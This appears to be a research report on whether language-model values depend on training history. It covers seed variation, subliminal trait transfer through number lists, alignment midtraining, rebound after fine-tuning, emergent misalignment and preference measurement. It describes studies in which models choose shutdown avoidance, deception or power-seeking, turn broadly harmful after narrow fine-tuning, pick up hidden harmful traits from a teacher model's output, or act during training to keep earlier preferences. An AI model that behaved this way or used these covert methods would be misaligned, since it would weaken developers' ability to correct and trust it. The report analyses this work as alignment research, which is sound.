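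A kappa of 1 means two models always give the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If models choose each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

The early peak may reflect a simple rule that every model learned first, since language models rely mainly on word frequencies early in training. The later disagreement is harder to interpret because the models were small and could not answer many of the questions. Some of the disagreement may come from different guesses. Larger models that know more might agree more often.

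Van der Wal and colleagues also tested the models for gender bias, which is closer to a value than anything else they measured. The results varied a lot between seeds, but the researchers suspect this was due to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models.

Because each seed changed both the weights and the data, these comparisons can't show which of the two mattered. The researchers also released models that were supposed to differ only in their initial weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that these models had not used different seeds for those weights. Any results that relied on them to isolate the effect of initial weights need to be rechecked.

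Networks can also reach the same abilities by different routes. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Dmitry Manning-Coe's talk *Same features, different encodings* compared grokking with ordinary steady learning on three simple tasks, including recognising handwritten digits. The networks learned the same features by both routes, but how efficiently they encoded them differed by up to a factor of ten. Similarly, very different Avida programs can perform the same logic function.

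### How closely this matches Avida

In Avida, populations that adapted to new rewards converged more in fitness than in genome length, which selection hardly affected. The copies in the BERT experiment showed a similar contrast. Their accuracy differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on sentences like those in their training data, but by up to 66.2 points on sentences for which the training data did not determine the answer.

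However, the experiment used only one pretrained ancestor, so it provides evidence about chance but not about history. The PolyPythias comparison cannot separate the effects of chance and history, because each set of initial weights had only one run.

Loosely constrained behaviours are also harder to identify in advance in a neural network than in Avida. In Avida, the experimenter sets the rewards and can check whether a mutation changes fitness. In a language model, researchers often infer from variation between runs that training left a behaviour open, so using the same variation as evidence that loosely constrained behaviours vary would be circular. A better test would add some swapped sentences to BERT's training data and check whether the copies became more alike.

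For values, the parallel is only suggestive. Neither experiment measured what models prefer or refuse, and neither followed the differences through post-training.

### When random starts agree

Changing the seed can't reveal every kind of path dependence. Suppose all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same result. An experimenter would never find the exception by trying more seeds, but a deliberate intervention might produce it easily, because picking out one possibility in 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices (2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵).

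A brief intervention early in training can have a lasting effect on what a neural network learns. In one toy example, a small network with two layers of 500 units learns a boundary between groups of points. Training with an L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the weights to the loss, leads it to a different boundary. If the penalty is removed after about the first 100 steps, the network does not return to the boundary it learns without the penalty, even after another 5,000 steps.

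This result is historically contingent, like that of the greedy walk on the three-mutation landscape. Some researchers would not call it path dependence, because the path makes practically no difference among the runs that ordinary training produces, and that is a reasonable use of the term. Developers don't choose their data and methods at random, so agreement between seeds is weak evidence that those choices don't matter.

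Deliberately chosen initial weights can have a large effect too. Meta-learning searches for initial weights from which a network learns a particular kind of problem well. When researchers used it on 430 models with four network designs, the differences in performance between designs shrank greatly or disappeared. Some apparent effects of a network's design may therefore come from combining that design with ordinary random initial weights. All four designs still did poorly on problems very different from those used in the search.

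The weights of a pretrained model are also initial weights, because all later post-training starts from them. Random initialization would almost certainly never produce them.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a different kind of evidence that a shared starting point matters. They found that one language model can acquire a trait from another's output even when that output has no apparent connection to the trait.

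In their best-known experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers, discarding any reply that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists and asked for its favourite animal. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

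Students could also acquire a teacher's harmful tendencies in the same way. The researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but students still gave unethical and dangerous answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the policy researcher Merve Hickok suspects some meaningful references to the traits remained in the data. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

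Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher takes a small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output, whatever the data, that step will not move it away from the teacher and will generally move it closer. The student can therefore come to resemble the teacher in ways unrelated to the output it imitates.

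A made-up network with a single internal quantity, g, shows why. Its number output is cg and its liking for owls is dg, where c and d are weights fixed at initialisation. Suppose c = 2, d = 3 and training the teacher to like owls raises g from 0 to 1. Its liking for owls rises to 3, and its number output rises to 2 as a side effect. A student with the same c and d that learns only to output 2 must also raise g to 1, so it likes owls just as much. But a student with c = −2 and d = 3 can output 2 only by lowering g to −1, which makes its liking for owls −3.

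With small gradient steps, the change in the student's liking is proportional to

d_S × c_S × c_T × d_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. If they have the same weights, this equals (cd)², which can't be negative. If their weights are unrelated, it is as likely to be negative as positive. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a version of this result for whole networks.

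They also tested it with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher learned to classify digits and had extra outputs that played no part in the task. The student learned only to imitate those extra outputs on random noise and never saw a digit or a label. It still classified 75.16% of digits correctly when it started with the teacher's initial weights. With different initial weights, it got 9.52% right, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

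### Passing a trait to a different model

The early experiments with language models seemed to fit this explanation. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that data from GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute the failure to how a trait affects a model's internal activity. An instruction to love owls has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to that activity. The student learns a similar vector because doing so helps it predict the teacher's output. But in another model, the vector for the same trait may affect number choices differently. When Blank and colleagues gave OLMo, an open model, its own steering vector for a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers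 that Qwen had produced under the same trait.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it produces the numbers. On this view, the links between numbers and animals just happen to result from the teacher's particular weights. Training on similar data doesn't recreate these links, so two models share them only if they start from very similar weights.

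Tang and colleagues tested which parts of a common start matter. They trained teachers to favour an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and compared these students with control students that had learned from unbiased models. They counted how often, across many training settings, a student became more likely to name the animal than every control. The table also gives the median increase in that probability among the students that exceeded every control.

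| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
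| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so a shared start isn't necessary. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a shared start is sufficient under certain conditions. It also means that the complete failure in Li and colleagues' small networks doesn't carry over to language models. Models that learn from similar text may develop some of the same links between numbers and animals, even from different initial weights.

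A shared start still makes a large difference. The medians leave out every student that did no better than its controls, so they overstate the typical effect between different models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

Whether initial weights or data matter more is less clear. Sharing initial weights helped more than sharing data order in Pythia, but sharing the text helped slightly more than sharing initial weights in OLMo. In both families, using the same pretrained model worked far better than sharing either one. Sharing the whole course of pretraining therefore seems to matter more than sharing only its random starting point.

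When students learned from the probabilities that a teacher gave to every possible next word, traits passed between models with different weights, data orders and texts, and pairs of the same model did not consistently do better. However, some of those probabilities were for animal names, so the signal was less hidden. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing the animal names left almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, but some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

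A model's ability to teach a trait also turned out to be separate from its ability to learn one. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining and found some stages that produced good teachers but poor students, and others that did the reverse. If a trait fails to pass between two particular models, either one might therefore still succeed when paired with a different model.

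A smaller experiment, *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, tested whether a preference for entertainment topics would transfer between five of the 410-million-weight PolyPythias models. Students with the same seed as their teacher had no clear advantage. Mostly only the models with seeds 3 and 4 could teach and learn the trait, and van der Wal and colleagues had identified those two runs as the outliers at this size. If two of the five seeds succeeded at random, the chance of getting exactly that pair would be one in ten, so the match may be a coincidence. But the unusual course of those two runs might also explain the result.

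### Is it an artefact of the training method?

Most of these experiments train the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank limits how many independent directions this addition can use, so a lower rank restricts the student more.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. Students that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher under Qwen's usual opening instructions mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers when given those instructions. Without them, at the same rank, they did so in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

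The dependence on context is a serious limitation because it suggests that a student may not have acquired a value, in the sense of a pattern that is stable across situations. Other experiments cast more doubt on the claim about LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each rank and found that transfer simply weakened as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But students with higher ranks also acquired the preference when trained with more varied data or a penalty on large changes. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small Pythia model even when they trained all its weights with plain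 gradient descent.

Restricting a student makes transfer stronger, which is surprising because developers often use such restrictions to prevent unwanted changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that the restrictions favour simple solutions. If a student can change only a little, adopting the teacher's general bias may be easier than learning the details of thousands of number lists.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal without a teacher. They trained a small Llama model on lists of uniformly random numbers and calculated which numbers pushed it away from naming the elephant. When they excluded from the loss the 27% of numbers that did this most, the model named the elephant 80% of the time, up from 17% before training. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between seeds and data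 orders of the same training recipe. Links between particular numbers and animals probably do little to help a model predict text, so training may leave many of them to chance, much as selection does with a neutral trait.

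## Whether values set early survive later training

In the subliminal learning experiments, researchers tested each student model soon after it had acquired a preference. The language models that people use are trained further after their first habits form, and this later training may reward different behaviour. Each new stage resembles the bacteria's move from glucose to maltose, and again raises the question of which traits from the old environment persist.

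Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then moves to preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, which use comparisons or scores. Before these stages, some developers add midtraining, which works like pretraining but uses a smaller set of documents chosen for a purpose.

### Opinions during post-training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that four models with 3 to 8 billion weights expressed during post-training. It used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. At each checkpoint, a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was for, against or neutral on the topic. The paper defined the model's value on a topic as the average probabilities of these three stances. This measure does not cover the model's conduct.

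Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions quickly, in a direction that depended on the data, even though the datasets were meant only to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, is mostly neutral on such topics. A Llama model trained on it became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, mostly in the first 9% of training. When the same model was instead trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset that leans towards agreement, it became 15 points more likely to support immigration.

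Preference optimisation on two popular datasets had less effect, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely realigns values. They attribute the generally weak effect to the data, because the better and worse answers in most pairs differ in style but hardly at all in values. One algorithm, SimPO, did however raise support on climate change by 27 points.

To test this, they generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it. When training treated the supporting answers as better, the algorithm DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points, compared with 2 points on ordinary data. But SimPO raised it by 15 points, compared with 18 on ordinary data, and a third algorithm, PPO, didn't change it. On this topic, the wider gap in values between the paired answers seems to have mattered mainly for DPO.

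PPO has a built-in reason to preserve the past. It subtracts a penalty, multiplied by a number β, for moving away from the model that entered the stage. If that model gives answer y the probability π₀(y), and the answer earns a reward r(y), the best possible result gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

Suppose a model opposes some policy in 10% of its answers and supports it in the rest. Training gives a reward of 1 for opposition and 0 for support, with a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the original model. With β = 1, opposition rises to only 23%. With β = 0.1, it rises above 99.9%. The reward is the same in both cases, but the starting point matters much more when the penalty is larger. Nothing in Avida corresponds to this penalty, which favors models that stay similar to their earlier selves.

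Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the finished products. Each fine-tuned model behaved very similarly to its finished counterpart on tests of misalignment, refusals and cheating on programming tasks. Google's later training stages had therefore not changed this behaviour much, though different later stages might, and other model families may differ.

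### Values in the pretraining text

The values that supervised fine-tuning establishes might depend on pretraining. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two options, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents that described AI systems in some of the same scenarios.

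| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios matching the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, but a large effect of pretraining survived. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one whose pretraining included documents about good behaviour made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text.

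However, the model trained with documents about bad behaviour ended up better behaved than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was only one model per condition. Either way, an early influence can persist even if the final behaviour doesn't resemble it.

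The post-training also directly targeted little of the behaviour being tested. Its safety examples mostly covered misuse, such as toxic requests, while the test scenarios involved deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have left a smaller difference.

Early exposure was not essential. Adding documents about good behaviour only in the last 1% of base training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training. Adding them throughout gave a rate of 13.2%, but used about ten times as many documents.

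Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found no simple advantage in starting early. They introduced refusals and rewritten harmful text at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at the beginning or at 20% worked best. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

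The effect of a much smaller intervention faded quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of a Llama model on about 2,500 documents that favoured compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers. The first scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare and the second 40%. After further training on 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, they scored 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both scored about 52%.

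The gap had disappeared, but some of the documents' effect may have remained. The second model's score rose by 11 points during the unrelated training, probably because ordinary instruction data improves answers on this test. Without a third model that had no animal training, it's hard to tell how much of the effect the first model retained. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added the documents after the model had learned to follow instructions, and they suggest that this is why their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues.

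The benefit of early documents lasted much longer when later training agreed with them. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the principles they should follow, then on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of good conduct. For every number of examples tested, models that had seen the documents behaved better than models trained only on the examples.

### A charter overridden by 164 examples

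*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with an earlier value. The models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. Midtraining documents described dispatchers who either followed an egalitarian charter or chose the cheapest crew. The models then learned from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

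Two versions of a model with 110 billion weights learned nearly opposite behavior from identical fine-tuning because they had first been trained on different documents. When the charter and profit motives later conflicted, the version trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the version trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposing motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, even though the earlier stage had used 190 million tokens. Across three models and widely varying amounts of midtraining, the mix of later examples mattered more than the amount of midtraining.

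The two-cue network from the previous section suggests why so few examples were enough. It has weights a and b, and ordinary examples fit perfectly whenever a + b = 1. Suppose that 2% of examples set the cues against each other and reward the second, so they fit only if b − a = 1. The loss is

L = 0.98(a + b − 1)² + 0.02(b − a − 1)².

A network that starts at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 already fits the ordinary examples, so they don't counteract a change that keeps a + b at 1. With a step size of 0.1, each step reduces the remaining error on the conflicting examples by 0.8%. After 500 steps, a has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.01. The share of conflicting examples affects how fast the network changes, but not where it ends up. Slight training pressure can therefore change a value that earlier training left undetermined, even if that value could otherwise last indefinitely.

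The change was hard to see in conversation because the charter model that now usually chose the cheapest crew still had knowledge of the charter, and its chat responses endorsed the charter about as often as before. By this report's definition, its commitment to the charter was no longer a value, because the commitment didn't hold across situations.

The documents also had limited influence on rules that later examples didn't demonstrate. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion weights. In a second setting, which used a fictional version of the Python programming language, compliance with rules the examples didn't demonstrate fell during fine-tuning.

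Most of these results come from one run per condition, in simple artificial tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the approach separately, and Baines and colleagues report that the effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

### Back towards the pretrained model

An older proposal is that models generally tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound.

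To test whether models resist fine-tuning, researchers saved three versions of a model during the process. They trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the margin was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, because the loss would also be lower if the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

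To test rebound, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

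Ji and colleagues explain this by the sizes of the datasets. In their theory, a small amount of new training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to its size:

size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ constant

In one theory, if the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. The theory likens the datasets to springs joined end to end, of which the weakest stretches furthest. But it describes a model that fits all the datasets together, while real training uses them one after another, and the most recent data can have a disproportionate effect.

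Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models towards safe or misaligned behaviour and then reversed the training. Behaviour quickly returned to its original level no matter how long the first stage had lasted, and misaligned behaviour was as easy to reverse as safe behaviour.

In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on a model that answers safely with probability p is

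−p × S + (1 − p) × U.

S is the chance that two safe answers continue with the same next word, and U is the same for unsafe answers. A negative result means a pull away from safety. With p = 0.9 and U = 0.1, the pull is −0.89 if every safe answer uses the same template (S = 1), but only −0.08 if safe answers are spread evenly over ten openings (S = 0.1). The pull acts against whatever the model currently does most, which explains why it works in both directions.

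Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster, even when the second stage of training used ordinary instruction data. The amount of pretraining may still matter, but developers can change the variety of the alignment data much more easily.

### Narrow training with broad effects

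Later training can do more than pull models back, and its effects can be hard to predict. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also began to give harmful advice and behave deceptively on unrelated subjects.

The usual explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Training on examples of harmful code then makes a malicious character more likely in general, instead of adding a single bad habit. A small change can have broad effects because the model already has most of what the change requires, much as one duplication in *E. coli* activated a transporter gene that the bacteria already had. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) go further in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* and argue that the broad change is easier for a model to learn than the narrow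 one.

The model's earlier state still affects the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answer to that question would become. They also tried different learning schedules to reach other solutions, but none clearly gave better broad behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. The outcome therefore depended more on the starting model than on the learning schedule.

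Good behaviour can also spread beyond the areas in which it was trained. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests in other areas. But in tests by Tice and colleagues, good values from pretraining did not protect against emergent misalignment.

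A little further training often undoes the damage. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a few training steps on harmless data removed most of the misaligned answers. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite work in which such repairs did not extend beyond chat-like situations, so a good score in conversation may overstate a model's recovery.

### Suppressed or removed

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the first stage of training still affected models after its visible effect had gone. They trained models in one direction, trained them in the opposite direction until their scores returned to the original level, and then repeated the first stage. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, although all of them had similar scores before the repeat. This happened with safe answers, misaligned answers and the tone of film reviews. A model that had recovered from emergent misalignment therefore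 needed only a few bad examples to relapse.

Much less of an unrewarded function survives in Avida. EQU needed 35 instructions in the organism from the 2003 experiment, and each instruction had a 0.0025 chance of being miscopied. If any error in those instructions breaks the function, the function survives one generation with probability 0.9975³⁵, or about 92%. Without selection, half of all lineages would lose it within eight generations. Some errors do no harm, so the function actually decays more slowly, but mutation keeps damaging code whether or not the organism uses it.

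Gradient training has no steady source of damage like mutation in digital evolution, so weights that support an unused ability may hardly change. Even directly penalizing the use of an ability can leave it in place. A language model writes an answer one word at a time, so training can block a harmful answer by making its opening words unlikely, without changing what the model would write after them.

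The pressure also fades as the behaviour becomes rare. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the effect of each training step is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a safe answer. This is 0.25 when safe and unsafe answers are equally common, and 0.001 when 99.9% are safe. Training therefore loses most of its effect long before it has removed whatever produces the unsafe answers.

The difference isn't absolute, because new tasks can overwrite weights that an old ability shares, and evolution strategies move weights at random, as mutation does. Faster relearning also doesn't prove that an ability stayed intact, since the first stage may have left only part of it. But the charter models give more direct evidence that knowledge can survive later training, even when it doesn't control the model's choices. After reinforcement learning, one of them often reasoned about ideas from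 the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

### Early values as a guide to later learning

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, holds that early values help shape the effects of later training. In this account, rewards build up many context-dependent influences on behaviour, called shards. Shards affect what a system does, and therefore what it experiences and what later rewards strengthen. For example, an agent that has learned to like one activity may rarely try another, so training has few chances to reward it for the other.

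It is most plausible that values set early survive later training when that training is reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own attempts. If an earlier stage has left an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and training samples 8,000 answers, there is a 45% chance that this answer never appears and so cannot be reinforced. Tice and colleagues also note that models have sometimes behaved during training in ways that kept their earlier preferences.

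The usual reply is that enough training overrides early values. In supervised training, the developer chooses the examples, so the model is trained on them whatever its early values. In reinforcement learning, developers can encourage exploration or choose tasks that draw out behaviour the model would otherwise rarely produce.

The charter experiments support both sides. The early documents determined what the model learned from the ambiguous examples, as shard theory predicts, but training on 164 clear examples then overrode their influence. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model that answered without reasoning first, versions with different midtraining ended up behaving much alike, with a small majority of choices going to the cheapest crew, even though reinforcement learning should have been the better case for shard theory. So far, early values seem to guide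 later learning mostly where later training leaves a choice open.

### Overlap and depth in language models

In the Avida experiments, lasting effects of history were associated with weak selection, overlapping rewards and long separation. The link with weak selection fits language models well. Their early values lasted when later training data didn't address them or was ambiguous about them, and often changed when the data clearly favored one side.

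The evidence on overlap is weaker. The benefit of Anthropic's documents lasted through 80,000 examples consistent with them, while the animal documents lost most of their benefit after a few thousand unrelated examples. That matches the difference between the Overlapping and Orthogonal environments, but the two experiments also differed in the models, the number of documents and the tests. The charter examples fit neither environment, because they conflicted with the earlier value rather than being unrelated to it.

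The evidence on depth fits the rule worst. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, more pretraining strengthened rebound, as the rule would suggest, but more alignment training made behaviour less stable. Huang and colleagues found faster relearning but no lasting effect on behaviour. The amount of charter midtraining also mattered less than the later examples. Depth in these studies usually means more data of one kind, whereas Bundy and colleagues sampled the same lineages at three points as they diverged.

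None of these studies varies both depth and overlap in that way. Baines and colleagues come closest, since they crossed the amount of midtraining with different mixes of later examples. But they ran most conditions only once, so they couldn't separate the effects of history from those of chance.

A closer equivalent would start with ten copies of one base model and train each on documents about a different set of values. Using the same documents with ten different seeds would be closer to Bundy's design but might produce founders too similar to be useful. The experimenters would save every copy after, say, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens. Separate copies of each of the 30 saved models would then go through three kinds of later training: one that rewards the original values along with new tasks, one in which those values don't affect the reward, and one that penalises them. Ten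 seeds for each combination would make 900 fine-tuning runs.

All the runs in one environment would use the same later data and the same number of steps. The experimenters would score every model on the same scales, both in conversation and in tasks where its choices have consequences, and divide the variation in scores into the parts due to adaptation, chance and history. They would also measure how quickly each model relearned its original values. If the Avida result carries over, history's share should grow with depth mainly where later training still rewards the old values. If the models penalised for the old values behave alike but those with deeper histories relearn them faster, depth would have an effect that ordinary tests don't detect.

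## Whether separately trained models arrive at similar values

The experiments on later training mostly started with one model and varied how it was trained next. Researchers have also compared finished models from rival companies and found them alike in several ways. Shared preferences among systems built on different continents could suggest that training leads to those values from many starting points, but much of the similarity may have a simpler cause.

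### Preferences from forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time and required it to answer "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times, and in both orders, to estimate how often the model preferred one outcome to the other.

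They then looked for a single ranking behind the choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with a standard deviation σ, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is Φ(0.71), or 76%. The researchers fitted the means and standard deviations to some of a model's choices and tested them on others. The better the predictions, the more coherent the preferences.

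More capable models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in under 1%. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another's. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models were pretrained on overlapping data.

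Greater coherence could by itself explain part of this trend, because noise in the measured utilities lowers the correlation between models. The measured correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of variation in each model's measured utilities that are not noise. If the true correlation between any two models were 0.8, the measured correlation would be 0.4 for two weak models with r = 0.5 and 0.76 for two strong ones with r = 0.95, even though the strong models' underlying values were no more alike.

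The main criticism is that such preferences depend on how researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between people in different countries. They also re-examined a finding from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o expressed no preference for every pair of countries when given that option, but unequal preferences returned when the option was removed.

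Mazeika and colleagues had already tested some of these objections. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version changed little when they translated the questions, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed them in the middle of a programming task. When the order of the options affects a model's answer, they interpret this as indifference between the options. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever was listed first, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000.

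That answers the objection about order well, but it doesn't address the lack of a neutral option. A forced choice can detect a slight leaning that has no effect when a model is free to treat two options equally. A leaning that disappears in that case is hardly a stable pattern across situations.

Later work has reproduced the coherence but raised doubts about its effect on behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer American and Chinese models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But when they tried to use the models' preferences to motivate better work, they found no reliable effect.

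Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices more consequential by requiring 20 models from ten developers to start on whichever task they chose. More capable models were again more coherent when choosing which questions to answer. The models' rankings of ten types of question had a median correlation of about 0.79, with explanations of concepts near the top and ethical judgements near the bottom. For professional tasks from nine industries, typical correlations were only 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed at all. When the models had free time but could only write, a labelling model classed 84% of their essays as "contemplative". When they had access to software tools and the web, their activities differed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

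### Similar answers, with some exceptions

Free-form answers avoid the problem of forced choices but are harder to compare. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity with software that converts a text's meaning into a list of numbers. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, compared with 10% to 20% for answers to unrelated requests. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

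Answers to the same request naturally resemble one another more than answers to different requests. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still exceeded the original study's 80% similarity threshold. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of the similarity. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of answers about time mentioned a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Neither study collected answers from people, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Wenger and Kenett that did, and it found models' answers much more alike than people's.

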